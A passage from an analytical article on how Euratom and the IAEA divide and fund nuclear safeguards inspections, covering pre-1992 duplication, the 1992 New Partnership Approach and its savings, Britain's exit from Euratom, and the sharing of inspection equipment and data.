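Money is not the EU's only consideration, or it would have tried to pass all of Euratom's work to the IAEA. The Commission couldn't close its inspectorate and still meet its duty under the Euratom treaty. It also has its own reasons to keep control of the inspection schedule and companies' information. The financial incentive to shift work to the IAEA matters more for tasks that either body could do and where the law leaves the choice open.

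### When the IAEA's budget is fixed

Under zero nominal growth, the IAEA's budget stays the same in euros, so its members don't pay less when the agency has less to do, although the table assumes they do. The agency uses any time it saves for something else.

In its current budget, the IAEA identified €4.4 million in efficiency savings for 2026 and 2027. It reinvested them to meet at least part of the growing demand for its services, rather than lowering members' dues.

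With a fixed IAEA budget, EU countries therefore don't save even the €21.40. If Euratom takes over a €100 task, they pay the full €100, and the other members don't save their €78.60. The IAEA has €100 more to spend on other inspections. When the IAEA drops a duplicate check at a European plant, no government saves anything, although the plant may lose less working time.

Some of the benefit may return to Europe as inspections. The IAEA's large new jobs include inspecting the plants in Finland and Sweden that will seal and bury spent nuclear fuel. Inspection days saved at a German fuel factory could go to those plants, but they could equally go to Iran or to the plant in Japan that will make fuel containing plutonium. Europeans have an interest in those inspections too, but a finance ministry can't count that as money returned.

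The IAEA's managers have a much stronger incentive than its member states to let Euratom do more of the work. Under a fixed budget, they can spend everything they save by dropping a task on other work, so they should be eager to rely more on Euratom as long as they can vouch for the result. The EU has no financial reason to agree, because Euratom would have to spend more, and this could make negotiations over the division of work harder.

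Dividing duplicated work is easier to agree on. Suppose both inspectorates carry out the same two checks, at €100 a check. If each does one and relies on the other's result, Euratom spends €100 less and the IAEA has €100 to use elsewhere. Both gain even with a fixed budget, and neither pays for the other's gain. The 1992 partnership relied on this kind of exchange.

The EU, too, saves money in this example only if the Commission employs fewer inspectors or buys less equipment. If the Commission moves the inspectors to other plants instead, the EU gets more inspection for the same money.

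A government that funds an IAEA project alone through voluntary contributions bears the full cost, whatever its percentage on the assessment scale. If the project becomes unnecessary, the government can keep the whole amount. European donors therefore have a direct reason to care about duplication in projects they sponsor themselves.

### What Britain had to replace

Britain's departure from Euratom shows what a country must build when it gives up a regional inspectorate. Euratom had applied safeguards at all of Britain's civil nuclear plants since the country joined the European Communities in 1973. In March 2017 the British government announced that it would leave Euratom along with the EU. Euratom's role in Britain ended with the transition period, on 31 December 2020.

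In Britain, Euratom sent people to look at containers and also did a good deal of work on records, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018). It checked operators' declarations automatically for lateness, errors and contradictions, evaluated the operators' measuring systems, and matched every declared shipment between zones anywhere in the EU with a declared receipt.

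The draft withdrawal agreement of November 2018 required Britain to have a national system with effectiveness and coverage equivalent to Euratom's. According to *BREXATOM* (Sudakovova, 2019), the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's existing nuclear regulator, had to recruit and train more safeguards inspectors. It also needed a new computer system to track nuclear material. The original plan was to have this working by the end of 2018, so that it could run alongside the European system before taking over in March 2019.

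Britain also had to negotiate a new agreement with the IAEA, because Euratom was a party to the existing one, which had been in force since 1978. It needed new nuclear co-operation agreements with countries outside the EU as well.

Much of the equipment already installed in Britain's plants belonged to Euratom, so Britain had to buy it. Under the draft agreement, Britain would take ownership of listed items at the end of the transition period, and an annex set out what Britain should reimburse to the EU and how to calculate the sum. From then on, Britain also had to pay the full cost of an inspectorate, which it had previously shared with the other EU countries.

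This list shows the kinds of cost more clearly than their size. Many of these costs are fixed. A database for tracking nuclear material probably costs nearly as much to build for one country as for several, and a training course needs a teacher whether ten people attend or fifty. Euratom still needed its own database and courses after Britain left, so Britain's new spending was probably greater than Euratom's saving, and Europe as a whole ended up paying more for the same coverage. Shipments between Britain and the EU also now start in one accounting system and end in another, so a single database can no longer match them automatically.

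After leaving Euratom, Britain had even less reason than the EU to take over work from the IAEA. Britain's basic share of the agency's budget is 3.8%, so it would save at most €3.80 if its national regulator took over a task that costs the IAEA €100.

Britain is unusual, though, because it is a nuclear-weapon state and, like France, chooses which plants the IAEA may inspect. According to the fact sheet, the IAEA took part in "some" of the inspections there. Euratom was probably the only inspectorate at most British plants, so there was little duplication to remove and no second inspectorate to take over when Euratom left.

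If Euratom disappeared, the IAEA would still inspect in Germany and Spain. Each government would have to set up its own accounting system, as Britain did, and the IAEA would probably inspect more, because it accepted lower limits on its inspections in return for Euratom's work. Countries outside the EU would bear about four fifths of the burden of that extra work, through either higher dues or fewer inspections elsewhere.

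## How inspections came to be duplicated before 1992

The 1973 agreement required the IAEA and Euratom to avoid unnecessary duplication, but their inspectors still had to work out how to inspect the same plants together. They settled on two arrangements. At plants handling low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium, IAEA inspectors watched Euratom inspectors at work, which became known as the observation regime. At enrichment plants and at plants handling plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two bodies formed joint teams. Both arrangements used far more inspectors than necessary.

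### An observer for every inspector

The observation regime put Article 14 of the Protocol into practice. The IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom did so that it could follow everything Euratom's inspectors did, as Mildenstein explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin.

IAEA observers probably ended up duplicating Euratom's effort because inspectors split up once inside a plant. Suppose Euratom sends three people to a fuel factory for two days. One reads the stock records, another weighs containers and the third measures enrichment. A single IAEA observer can watch only one of them at a time, so the agency would have to rely on Euratom's findings for the other two tasks. Three observers can watch all three tasks, but the visit then takes twelve person-days instead of six.

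The IAEA could have sent one observer to move between the three tasks at random, for a total of eight person-days. This would have resembled Fischer's plan for duplicate samples and had the same weakness, because a single observer would probably miss an isolated mistake.

### How the joint teams worked

The Council of the European Communities approved joint teams in September 1977, seven months after the 1973 agreement took effect. The rules appear in the European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979), which dealt with a separate safeguards agreement for Britain. The Commission expected the British rules to give the same practical results as those under the 1973 agreement.

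A joint team of Euratom and IAEA inspectors was to carry out all routine inspection at a plant. It had no leader and divided the tasks among its members. Any member could do a job that needed only one person, but both organisations had to take part in jobs that needed more. The team worked from shared papers and gave each organisation an identical copy of the data. Requests to the operator normally went through the Euratom inspector, and the IAEA inspector went along whenever the IAEA thought it necessary.

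Much of this was sensible. The rule for one-person jobs is close to the "one job, one person" rule of 1992, and Euratom later said that joint teams had very often worked that way.

Other rules also allowed duplicate work. The team planned its sampling together, but each organisation could analyse its own samples. If both wanted a seal on a container, they were supposed to share one. Until they had a seal that both accepted, however, each could attach its own, which left two seals to check.

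The Commission's document also includes worked examples of how many days each inspectorate would spend at typical plants. The examples go beyond the plants with joint teams and include a power station running on natural or low-enriched uranium.

| Type of plant | Euratom, person-days a year | IAEA, person-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plant for fast-reactor fuel | 670 | 630 |
| Factory making mixed plutonium-uranium fuel | 530 | 500 |
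| Fuel store at a fast breeder reactor | 300 | 300 |
| Zero-energy breeder reactor | 300 | 290 |
| Gas-cooled power station | 50 | 48 |
| Fast breeder reactor | 50 | 45 |

Across the six examples, the IAEA's days total 95% of Euratom's. At the fuel factory, the planners listed 13 tasks and gave both bodies the same number of days for 11 of them, including 40 days each to examine records. Euratom got extra time only for the physical inventory and clean-out operations.

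Two inspectors can spend equal time on a set of records without duplicating work, if they split the records between them. The reprocessing plant provides stronger evidence of duplication, because the planners expected 350 measurements a year of material entering the process and allotted 350 days each to Euratom and the IAEA. One of the two inspectors was therefore there mainly to watch, unless each measurement needed two people.

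Some of the estimates were also rough. The fuel factory's totals include 100 days for each body at additional inspection points, a figure that the Commission's own note calls "not based on calculations". The legal ceilings did little to correct this. The example factory held and processed 300 kg of plutonium a year, so the formula in the 1973 agreement would give a ceiling of 30 × √300, or about 520 IAEA days, slightly more than the 500 in the plan.

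### How much effort it took by 1990

The best figures come from *Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 article by two IAEA officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo. Fuel fabrication plants accounted for 60% of the inspection effort under the 1973 agreement. In 1995 the two inspectorates dealt with only seven of these plants, compared with 46 research reactors and critical assemblies and 40 power reactors running on ordinary uranium fuel.

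Two of the plants, both inspected by joint teams, made mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which combines plutonium and uranium. The IAEA spent about 650 person-days a year at one and 400 at the other. It spent another 450 at a low-enriched uranium plant under the observation regime. In 1990 and 1991 its total for all the countries under the agreement was about 3,000 person-days a year, so these three plants took roughly half. Thorstensen and Chitumbo call them extreme cases but also say the effort was much higher than such plants required.

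Duplication was only part of the problem at the MOX plants, where the inspection methods would have been expensive even if the IAEA had been the only inspectorate in Europe. At the first plant, inspectors used a labour-intensive scheme called "follow-up and balancing of mixes". At one plant, apparently the second, inspectors were present continuously. The IAEA's 400 inspector-days a year amount to slightly more than one inspector every day, weekends included.

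The uranium plant shows more clearly how much inspection effort observation took. Its 450 days cover only the IAEA's inspectors. If Euratom sent as many people, as the observation regime implied, the plant received about 900 person-days of inspection a year, or between three and four inspectors on an average working day, assuming 250 working days a year. They were verifying material that nobody could use in a weapon without enriching it much further.

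Laboratories also analysed more samples than necessary. The IAEA took over 300 samples for analysis in Euratom countries in 1990. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that Euratom took at least as many, for a total of more than 600, and judge that about half that total would have been enough. Every extra sample had to be sent to a laboratory, and each body used its own.

The Euratom half of that total is an assumption, and the extent of the duplication depends on it. If Euratom took about 300 samples, the IAEA was taking as many samples as Euratom, rather than adding the "thin" layer that Fischer had planned. If Euratom took 1,500, the IAEA was duplicating only a fifth of them, which is close to Fischer's plan.

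Euratom and the IAEA were also developing separate video surveillance systems, although they had agreed to co-operate. According to *Main features of the Euratom-IAEA safeguards R and D cooperation programme*, they signed a general co-operation programme in 1975, and in May 1981 they exchanged letters naming surveillance, measurement, data handling and training as areas for joint work. A decade later, Thorstensen and Chitumbo found that in most cases the two bodies were still doing their research separately.

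### Why the rule against duplication failed

The most direct cause was that both inspectorates needed their own evidence. The joint-team rules required the team to give each organisation everything it needed "to draw its own independent conclusion". The 1973 agreement also required independent measurements, and it prohibited "unnecessary" duplication without defining it. An IAEA inspector who skipped a measurement to save a day risked having no evidence from it, while one who attended unnecessarily was unlikely to get into trouble. This difference in risk is an inference, but it would explain why both inspectorates kept sending inspectors to the same measurements.

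Rivalry between the two inspectorates made the duplication worse. Euratom had been inspecting before the IAEA arrived. James Larrimore, who joined the IAEA's safeguards department in 1985 and later helped to write its inspection criteria, recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the two came to compete. The argument centred on the requirement for independent measurements. Countries with large nuclear programmes felt that they were being inspected too much, while the IAEA kept pushing for more effective safeguards.

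The arrangements were also hard to revise. Euratom and the IAEA had worked out their general rules for calculating inspection effort in 1971 and 1972. The rules called for reviews as technology and experience advanced, but by 1979 nobody had reviewed them, even though joint teams had made them partly obsolete. The European Commission said it preferred to write a new text for Britain because updating the old one might have upset "delicate compromises" reached in long and difficult talks with the IAEA.

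That left most of the detail to the attachments, which the two bodies negotiated separately for each plant. An official working on one attachment could defend 40 days for records or 80 for measurements, since each figure looks reasonable by itself. A negotiation about a single plant was probably not a natural place to consider whether the total for Europe was reasonable. The Liaison Committee could have considered the total, since its yearly review was supposed to cover estimates of inspection effort. It did so in 1991, after the joint teams had been running for well over a decade.

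Money probably played a smaller part. Each body paid for its own inspectors, so neither had much financial reason to question the other's staffing. But that can't explain why the IAEA kept paying for its own observers when it could have stopped at any time by relying more on Euratom. Its need for its own evidence is a better explanation.

### The pressure for a review

The IAEA was short of money before the crises of 1991. According to papers it prepared for its General Conference (IAEA 1990), a group of member states discussed how to finance safeguards, including whether voluntary contributions could pay for some of the work. The group asked the director general to project the safeguards budget for 1991 to 2000. According to the IAEA, its nearly flat budgets had to cover a growing number of plants and amount of nuclear material.

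In 1991 it also emerged that Iraq, which had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, had been running an extensive nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA acknowledges that its safeguards had not detected the programme. The discovery led to a fundamental review of the safeguards system, which had concentrated on declared plants. The heavy inspection effort in Europe became harder to defend, because more inspection days at a German fuel factory would not have uncovered a secret programme in Iraq.

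The European Commission made a broader version of this argument in a conference paper, *The role of regional systems in international non-proliferation safeguards* (1993). It said that about 80% of the IAEA's safeguards resources in 1990 went to countries or regions where the probability of diversion was low or non-existent. The Commission blamed this on the principle of non-discrimination, under which the agency treats states alike whatever it thinks of their intentions, and suggested giving more responsibility to national and regional systems.

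The proposal suited the Commission, which ran the largest such system. The proposal's figure also depends on knowing in advance which countries are safe, and Iraq had just shown how wrong the official picture of a country could be. One can doubt the Commission's ranking of countries and still accept that 450 IAEA inspection days at one low-enriched uranium plant was a poor use of a fixed budget.

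The IAEA was also taking on comprehensive safeguards in Argentina and Brazil, and then in many of the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union, several of which had large nuclear programmes. The post-Soviet work meant that the agency urgently needed any inspectors it could free, but it can't have prompted the European review, which began three months before the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991.

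Until the late 1980s, the IAEA's inspection practice varied around the world. In 1987 Jon Jennekens, the new head of its safeguards department, started a project to write uniform criteria, with Larrimore as technical secretary. From 1991 these criteria specified what the agency considered necessary to meet its obligations. They probably made the excess inspections in Europe easier to see, because officials could now compare what inspectors did at a plant with what the IAEA said it needed.

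In September 1991 the senior level of the Liaison Committee set up a working group to look for better ways to co-operate. According to Euratom's later account, the two organisations had found in that year's joint review a high level of duplication and methods that used an unreasonable number of inspectors. They also concluded that the effort was vastly greater than the IAEA's effort outside the Euratom countries and was wasting the agency's resources.

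Thorstensen and Chitumbo, writing from the IAEA's side, diagnose much the same problem. Both accounts were written after the reform, when each organisation had reason to make the old system look bad, but they agree on the main point and neither makes its own inspectorate look good. In April 1992 the working group's reports went to the Liaison Committee with a recommendation to abandon both observation and joint teams.

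## How the New Partnership Approach divided the work, and what it saved

Euratom and the IAEA acted on the working group's recommendation within weeks. On 28 April 1992, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner for energy, signed the New Partnership Approach in Brussels. It replaced the observation regime and the joint teams with a system in which the two inspectorates would plan together, split the tasks and use each other's results.

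The process had taken seven months, which was quick given that the two organisations had barely changed their rules on inspection effort since 1972. Larrimore credits good will. Not having to amend the 1973 agreement probably also helped.

The details took much longer. According to Thorstensen and Chitumbo, a technical group from both bodies began working out practical arrangements for each type of plant in July 1992. The two sides also revised the Liaison Committee's procedures, but didn't finish until 26 November 1993. Earlier that month, the minister Tim Eggar told the British Parliament that the negotiations had made considerable progress but were still going on (Hansard, 1993). He added that Britain, which helped to pay for both inspectorates, attached particular importance to sorting out who inspected what. In early 1995, the new arrangements were still not in place for some types of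 plant.

In June 1992, Blix had to reassure the IAEA's Board that the agency was not delegating its tasks to Euratom. The IAEA also presented the partnership modestly, listing it in a bulletin article under "rationalization and administrative streamlining", together with wider use of the agency's offices in Toronto and Tokyo.

### One job, one person

The central rule of the new approach is "one job, one person". One inspector from either body does each task once, and quality checks let both bodies use the result.

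As an invented example, suppose Euratom and the IAEA both need to weigh 40 containers at a fuel factory. If each weighs 20 and then reweighs four of the other's as a check, each does 24 weighings instead of the 40 it would do alone, and still has some first-hand evidence about the other's work. A check can take other forms, such as testing the scale against a known weight.

The 1992 agreement formalized what joint teams had often done already and extended it to the uranium plants, where there was the most to gain.

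The rule works only if both bodies want the same job done. The IAEA can't use a Euratom weighing if it would have picked a different container or needed a more accurate scale. So the partners also committed to common inspection plans, procedures, instruments and methods for each type of plant.

Officials agree on a list of tasks for a whole type of plant and then divide the list, so they have fewer occasions to argue over whether a second measurement is "unnecessary".

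Euratom and the IAEA each kept the right to decide which checks they need to meet their own obligations, as Mildenstein explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin. They also agreed to keep their joint work under the 1973 agreement separate from Euratom's work under its own treaty, so Euratom can still make additional inspections for its own purposes, whatever the two decide about the shared ones.

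The practical arrangements are in working papers that the lower level of the Liaison Committee regularly reviews and updates. So officials can change the procedure for spent-fuel stores, for example, without renegotiating any agreement that governments have signed.

It is less clear how far one person can stand in for both bodies. Under the Protocol to the 1973 agreement, the IAEA carries out its inspections at the same time as Euratom's. Mildenstein therefore advises caution about applying "one job, one person" in full without Euratom's involvement. Her employer, the Commission, has an obvious interest in that reading, but the Protocol's wording supports it. In practice, however, she notes that IAEA inspectors have made some unannounced inspections alone, without telling the Commission beforehand.

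The partners also agreed to use equipment instead of inspectors wherever they could, and to share laboratory work, research and training. Equipment saves inspection days only if both bodies trust what it records, so they had to agree on how to protect it from tampering.

### A year at a light-water reactor

The new approach covered forty light-water reactors (reactors cooled by ordinary water) that ran on uranium fuel without added plutonium. The division of work is clearest in the arrangement for these reactors.

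Inspectors verify the physical inventory once a year and make three shorter interim inspections at quarterly intervals. The inspections are quarterly because the IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium in spent fuel, roughly enough for one bomb, within three months. Inspectors make extra visits when they have to verify a shipment of spent fuel.

Cameras do much of the monitoring between visits. At an interim inspection, a Euratom inspector can remove the sealed camera unit that has been recording since the last visit and install another. A device on each unit indicates where the inspector installed and removed it, which helps the IAEA rely on recordings its own staff did not collect. People from both bodies then review the recordings together in Luxembourg, where Euratom's inspectorate has its headquarters.

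One technically competent inspector from either body can therefore make the quarterly visit, and the two bodies can split these visits equally. Three visits a year to each of 40 reactors makes 120 visits. If each body sent one inspector to every visit, the two would make 240 trips in total. If each took 60 visits, they would make 120 trips, half as many for each body.

Staff from both sides still have to carry out the review in Luxembourg, however. Some of the work has only moved from the reactor to an office, so counting inspection days overstates the saving.

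Thorstensen and Chitumbo describe this arrangement as agreed but not fully in use. In early 1995 the two bodies were still preparing to try it at selected reactors and working on a tamper-indicating device for one of the camera systems. The arrangement therefore can't have contributed much to the savings reported that year.

The quarterly visits have since become less frequent under integrated safeguards, a lighter mix of routine and random inspections. The IAEA and the Commission agreed on the arrangements in January 2010, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010).

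### Plants that make uranium fuel

The IAEA allows itself a year to detect a loss of low-enriched uranium, so plants that make fuel from it don't need frequent visits.

The partners agreed on one physical inventory a year, plus interim inspections whose number depends on the plant. There should be no more than five interim inspections a year, provided the partners plan them to meet the IAEA's requirements. The IAEA sends one inspector to each interim inspection.

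At one German plant, the New Partnership Approach cut the IAEA's effort from 450 person-days a year to 65. At a guess, 15 of those might go to five interim visits of three days each, with one IAEA inspector, and the other 50 to the inventory, with five people for ten days. That is enough for a substantial yearly check.

The weak point of such a schedule is the time between visits. An inspector who comes six times a year sees only a few of the fuel assemblies that leave the plant. In 1995 Euratom and the IAEA were discussing instruments that would measure every finished assembly with nobody present. Such instruments could make inspection more thorough and take less of inspectors' time.

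### Plants that make plutonium fuel

Inspection work is harder to reduce at MOX plants. A weapon-maker could separate the plutonium in fresh MOX fuel fairly quickly, so the IAEA aims to detect a loss within about a month. Euratom and the IAEA therefore can't simply space out their visits as they might at a uranium plant.

At the MOX plant with continuous inspection, Euratom and the IAEA planned to cut inspectors' presence to four or five days a month and use instruments to track the plutonium the rest of the time. The IAEA also began to send only one inspector to most interim inspections. Its inspection effort at the plant fell from about 410 person-days a year to 290 in 1993, and it expected to reach 150 once all the equipment was installed.

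One inspector working four or five days a month accounts for only 48 to 60 person-days a year. The remaining 90 or more presumably cover the yearly inventory and the visits that need several people. Instruments can replace waiting and watching more easily than they can replace the inventory.

At the other MOX plant, the main change was dropping the "follow-up and balancing of mixes" scheme. Inspection effort fell from about 650 person-days a year to 330. The plant was also not fully operating at the time, so inspectors had less to follow.

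### The fall in IAEA inspection days

On Thorstensen and Chitumbo's figures, the IAEA's total effort in the countries under the 1973 agreement fell by 60%.

| Place | IAEA person-days a year, before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries under the 1973 agreement | 3,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
| German uranium fuel plant | 450 | 65 | 86% |
| MOX plant that dropped the balancing scheme | 650 | 330 | 49% |
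| MOX plant with continuous inspection | 410 | 290 | 29% |

Two large facilities had shut down in the meantime, which would have reduced the total even if Euratom and the IAEA had changed nothing. Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not say how many days these facilities had required.

The other figures give a rough estimate of the fall at the facilities that stayed open. The three plants in the table together saved 825 days, a little under half of the total fall of 1,800. The other 975 days were saved elsewhere, including at the two facilities that closed. If the closures accounted for all 975, the facilities that stayed open went from 2,025 days to 1,200, a fall of 41%. If the closures accounted for only 500, the fall at the facilities that stayed open was 52%.

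A stricter comparison would also leave out the first MOX plant, because it wasn't fully operating. In the worst case for the reform, which attributes all 975 days to the closures, inspection at the remaining places still fell from 1,375 days to 870, or by about 37%. This is only an estimate, because the figures are rounded and may not all come from the same year.

The worst case is probably too pessimistic, because the IAEA also reduced its visits to small sites. The new approach covered 46 research reactors and similar installations, and 128 locations that hold nuclear material outside dedicated nuclear facilities. Cutting two person-days a year at each site would save 348 person-days a year.

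Thorstensen directed one of the IAEA's safeguards divisions and Chitumbo headed a section within it, so they were reporting on a reform their own department had helped make. I doubt this distorted the counts much, because the agency records its inspection days routinely.

 The attribution deserves more doubt, because officials tend to credit a reform with everything that improved after it.

### How much of this came from sharing

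Sharing tasks can explain only part of the fall in IAEA inspection days. At the German uranium plant, the IAEA had probably been watching about 450 days of Euratom work a year. An equal split would have given each body 225 days, but the IAEA went down to 65. The further drop of 160 days must mean either that the plant received less inspection or that Euratom did more than half of it.

The better-documented reason for the savings is that the IAEA inspected less. According to Thorstensen and Chitumbo, it limited visits to uranium fuel plants and small sites mainly to those its own safeguards criteria required. It had evidently been making other visits too, which in principle it could have dropped without a partner.

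The known causes of the halving in inspection days at one MOX plant are the abandoned balancing scheme and the plant's reduced operation, not an even split of work between the two inspectorates. Of the sites in the table, the other MOX plant may show the effect of sharing most clearly, because the IAEA began sending one inspector to most interim visits there. That plant had the smallest saving, at 120 days.

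The partnership still mattered, because the IAEA had been free to drop surplus visits for years and had not done so. In the negotiations, officials from both bodies had to go through the plants type by type and ask what each visit was for. The IAEA also gained some assurance that Euratom would still be there when its own inspectors were not. Both effects probably contributed to the cuts, though the figures don't show them separately.

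It is also hard to tell from person-days whether inspections remained as effective. Thorstensen and Chitumbo maintain that the IAEA still carried out every activity in its criteria. A European Parliament summary of a later Commission report, which covers the period around 2000, calls the co-operation effective and reports no diversion of material. Both judgements come from the inspectorates themselves. Even poor inspections would probably have found no diversion if nobody in these countries was trying to divert anything.

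### Who gained

The IAEA's gain was the most visible. If we assume an inspector spends 100 days a year inside plants, 1,800 days is a year's work for 18 inspectors. The agency moved effort elsewhere, including to the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union, so its members got more inspection rather than a smaller bill.

Countries outside Europe may have benefited in another way. The IAEA began field trials of some of the partnership's cheaper procedures under Programme 93+2, its project to strengthen safeguards after the discoveries in Iraq. In 1997 Larrimore proposed using the procedures more widely. Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought this possible where a partner had the necessary technical capabilities. Euratom's capabilities were unusual: it had more than 30 years of experience, its own laboratories and computer systems, and staff who could calibrate instruments and verify seals.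 The IAEA could rely much less on a country with a small, new inspectorate.

Plant operators also gained, because they had fewer inspectors to look after and a single set of procedures, which made conflicting demands less likely. If the German uranium plant provided an escort for every inspector, the IAEA's cut alone freed 385 escort-days a year, well over one full-time job. In return, operators had to send precise information in advance about production runs, shipments and deliveries, so that the inspectorates could plan fewer and better-timed visits. This added office work, but the exchange was probably a good one for most plants.

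It is much less clear whether Euratom's own inspectors had less to do. Thorstensen and Chitumbo count only IAEA days. In its 1997 review of the partnership's first five years, Euratom said the new arrangements had been introduced gradually since 1992 and were designed to prevent unnecessary duplication, but that aim does not show whether Euratom's workload fell.

Piotr Szymanski, then Euratom's director of safeguards, later made a similar point at a forum on the Middle East organised by the IAEA (2011). He argued that regional systems can make international safeguards more cost-effective by sharing resources with the IAEA. This argument also doesn't address the regional body's own costs.

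How much each partner saved depends on how they replaced the observers. Suppose an inspection under the observation regime took ten days of work by Euratom and ten days of watching by the IAEA. If the IAEA cut its presence to two days of spot checks, it would save eight days and Euratom would save none. If the partners split the work evenly and each added a day of checks on the other, each would spend six days and save four. The total is 12 days in both cases, but the European Commission saves money only in the second.

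Euratom's effort at the shared plants probably fell somewhat. The partners reduced the number of common inspections, and the balancing scheme at the MOX plant had occupied inspectors from both bodies. Euratom can also skip every quarterly reactor visit that the IAEA makes alone. But Euratom could have used the time saved for inspections under its own treaty, for example in France.

Later totals don't show whether the New Partnership Approach produced a saving. In 2016 Euratom had more than 130 inspectors, who made 1,167 inspections. Showing a saving would require a comparable count from 1990, adjusted for the countries that had joined the EU since then. Austria, Finland and Sweden joined in 1995, and Finland and Sweden had nuclear power plants.

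### How much inspection is still joint

The partnership remains in force. In 2017 the Commission said that Euratom carried out around 60% of its inspections jointly with the IAEA. At that rate, about 700 of Euratom's 1,167 inspections in 2016 would have been joint and about 470 by Euratom alone.

Many of Euratom's 470 solo inspections were probably in France and Britain, where the IAEA inspected only certain installations. Britain's departure should therefore have raised the share of inspections done jointly. If, for example, 200 of the solo inspections and none of the joint ones had been in Britain, the joint share without Britain would have been about 72%.

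Inspectors on a joint inspection can do different tasks, as "one job, one person" requires at a large inventory, so joint inspections don't necessarily duplicate work. The 60% figure measures how often both bodies took part, but not whether their inspectors divided the work well or one mostly observed the other. It does show that, 25 years after the agreement, sending one inspector on behalf of both had not become the normal way to inspect a European plant.

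## Sharing instruments, laboratories and research

Under the New Partnership Approach, cameras, seals and detectors replaced some of the inspectors' work. When two inspectorates rely on the same device, they have to settle who buys it, who repairs it and who sees its data. The 1973 agreement has no formula for splitting the price of a camera. Mildenstein notes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin that Euratom and the IAEA have since made practical arrangements to buy hardware and software together. In 2017 the Commission said the two share the cost of verification equipment, but it didn't say in what proportions.

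The proportions probably vary a lot, because "sharing" can mean several things. Two inspectorates may develop a camera together and then each buy their own, or one may buy a device that both use.

### Who buys, installs and replaces the equipment

The IAEA developed its current cameras over more than five years with other inspectorates, national support programmes and commercial suppliers, according to *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (Hadfi, 2014). It planned to replace more than 1,200 cameras worldwide within four or five years. Euratom buys equipment of this type under its own contract with Dr Neumann Elektronik. Stotles' *Framework supply contract regarding the supply of NGSS equipment, software and service*, a copy of the procurement notice, lists the contract's value as €4 million. A framework contract sets the terms for future orders, so the Commission may spend less.

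In other cases the Commission pays for equipment that also serves the IAEA. Spent fuel under water gives off a faint glow called Cherenkov light, and a digital viewer helps an inspector use it to check that an assembly in a storage pond is spent fuel. Stotles' *Framework supply contract regarding the acquisition of supplies and services* records a €400,000 Commission contract for such viewers, which inspectors also use in joint inspections with the IAEA. The contract also covers repairs, upgrades, training and spare parts. A maintenance contract in DevelopmentAid's *Maintenance of Mirion equipment used for safeguards in Europe* (2024) covers both joint and Euratom-only use. If the IAEA would otherwise have brought its own instruments, the EU is saving the agency money without any payment between them.

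Inspectors can sometimes use instruments that the plant operator already owns. At Georges Besse II, a French enrichment plant, Euratom commissioned a system that stores readings from the operator's scales, so nobody had to install a second set. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, then wrote software that lets inspectors trace a particular drum of uranium through the plant (Gonçalves, Abousahl and colleagues, 2014, *The European Commission Cooperative Support Programme*). Euratom, the IAEA and the operator all agreed to the software.

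An owner who shares a device with the IAEA gives up some control over it. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) sets out the IAEA's conditions for sharing equipment with plant operators and national or regional inspectorates. The device stays under an IAEA seal or a common one, and the partner can open it only when the IAEA is present. The IAEA must also approve and install every upgrade and software patch. If a shared detector fails at a plant in Spain, the repair may have to wait for IAEA staff to come from Vienna. Swapping a whole sealed unit, as Euratom inspectors can do with reactor cameras, avoids some of this delay.

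Replacements for shared tools also have to suit both bodies. For more than two decades, inspectorates reviewed their camera recordings with a program called GARS, which had become hard to maintain by 2021. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes its successor, which the IAEA and Euratom both tested. The new program plays recordings from old and new cameras side by side, so an inspectorate can switch software without replacing every camera at once.

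### Relying on data that somebody else collected

An inspectorate that uses a shared camera needs to know that the pictures came from that camera at the right time, and that nobody has changed them. The sensor, its cables and its electronics sit in a tamper-indicating housing, which shows traces if anyone opens it. In a public-key system, the camera also uses a secret key to attach a digital signature to each picture. The inspectorate checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. If someone changes the picture afterwards, the check fails.

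The device has to sign the data before anyone can interfere with them. If a camera sends a picture over an unprotected cable to a computer that signs it, someone could feed in a false picture and get a valid signature. A signature also does not prove what was in front of the sensor. Tolk and Zendel point out that an adversary could put shielding or another radiation source near a detector, which would then produce a properly signed but misleading measurement.

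The IAEA designs its equipment to withstand an opponent who has a country's resources and knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys. Partners find this frustrating and often ask why the agency doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that the trust partners want would often let them alter the equipment or the data, and the IAEA could then no longer show that its conclusion was independent. Unless the director general orders otherwise, the agency must treat a partner as a potential adversary. This applies even to a partner as close as Euratom, because the IAEA's findings also have to convince governments outside Europe.

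The timing of data sharing also matters, because every measurement has some error. If a detector reads 2% low and the operator finds out before reporting its stock, the operator could declare 2% less than it has and hide the difference. The IAEA therefore shouldn't share readings until the operator has made its declaration. A partner with live access would also learn immediately when a device had failed.

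One solution is to give each body its own copy of the data. The new IAEA cameras let several inspectorates review the same data independently. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, has built a device that copies data from an operator's instruments. It splits off the signal as close to the sensor as possible and sends inspectors an exact, authenticated copy without disturbing the plant. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) reports a field test at Springfields in Britain.

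Inspectors from both bodies still have to review the recordings. Euratom is now introducing an AI tool that cuts the events needing manual review by 98%, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The centre says the tool still finds everything that matters. But if the IAEA relied on the same tool, both bodies would overlook anything it missed, so the IAEA would need to run its own tests of the tool or check a random sample of the discarded events.

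### Laboratories in Karlsruhe, Sellafield and La Hague

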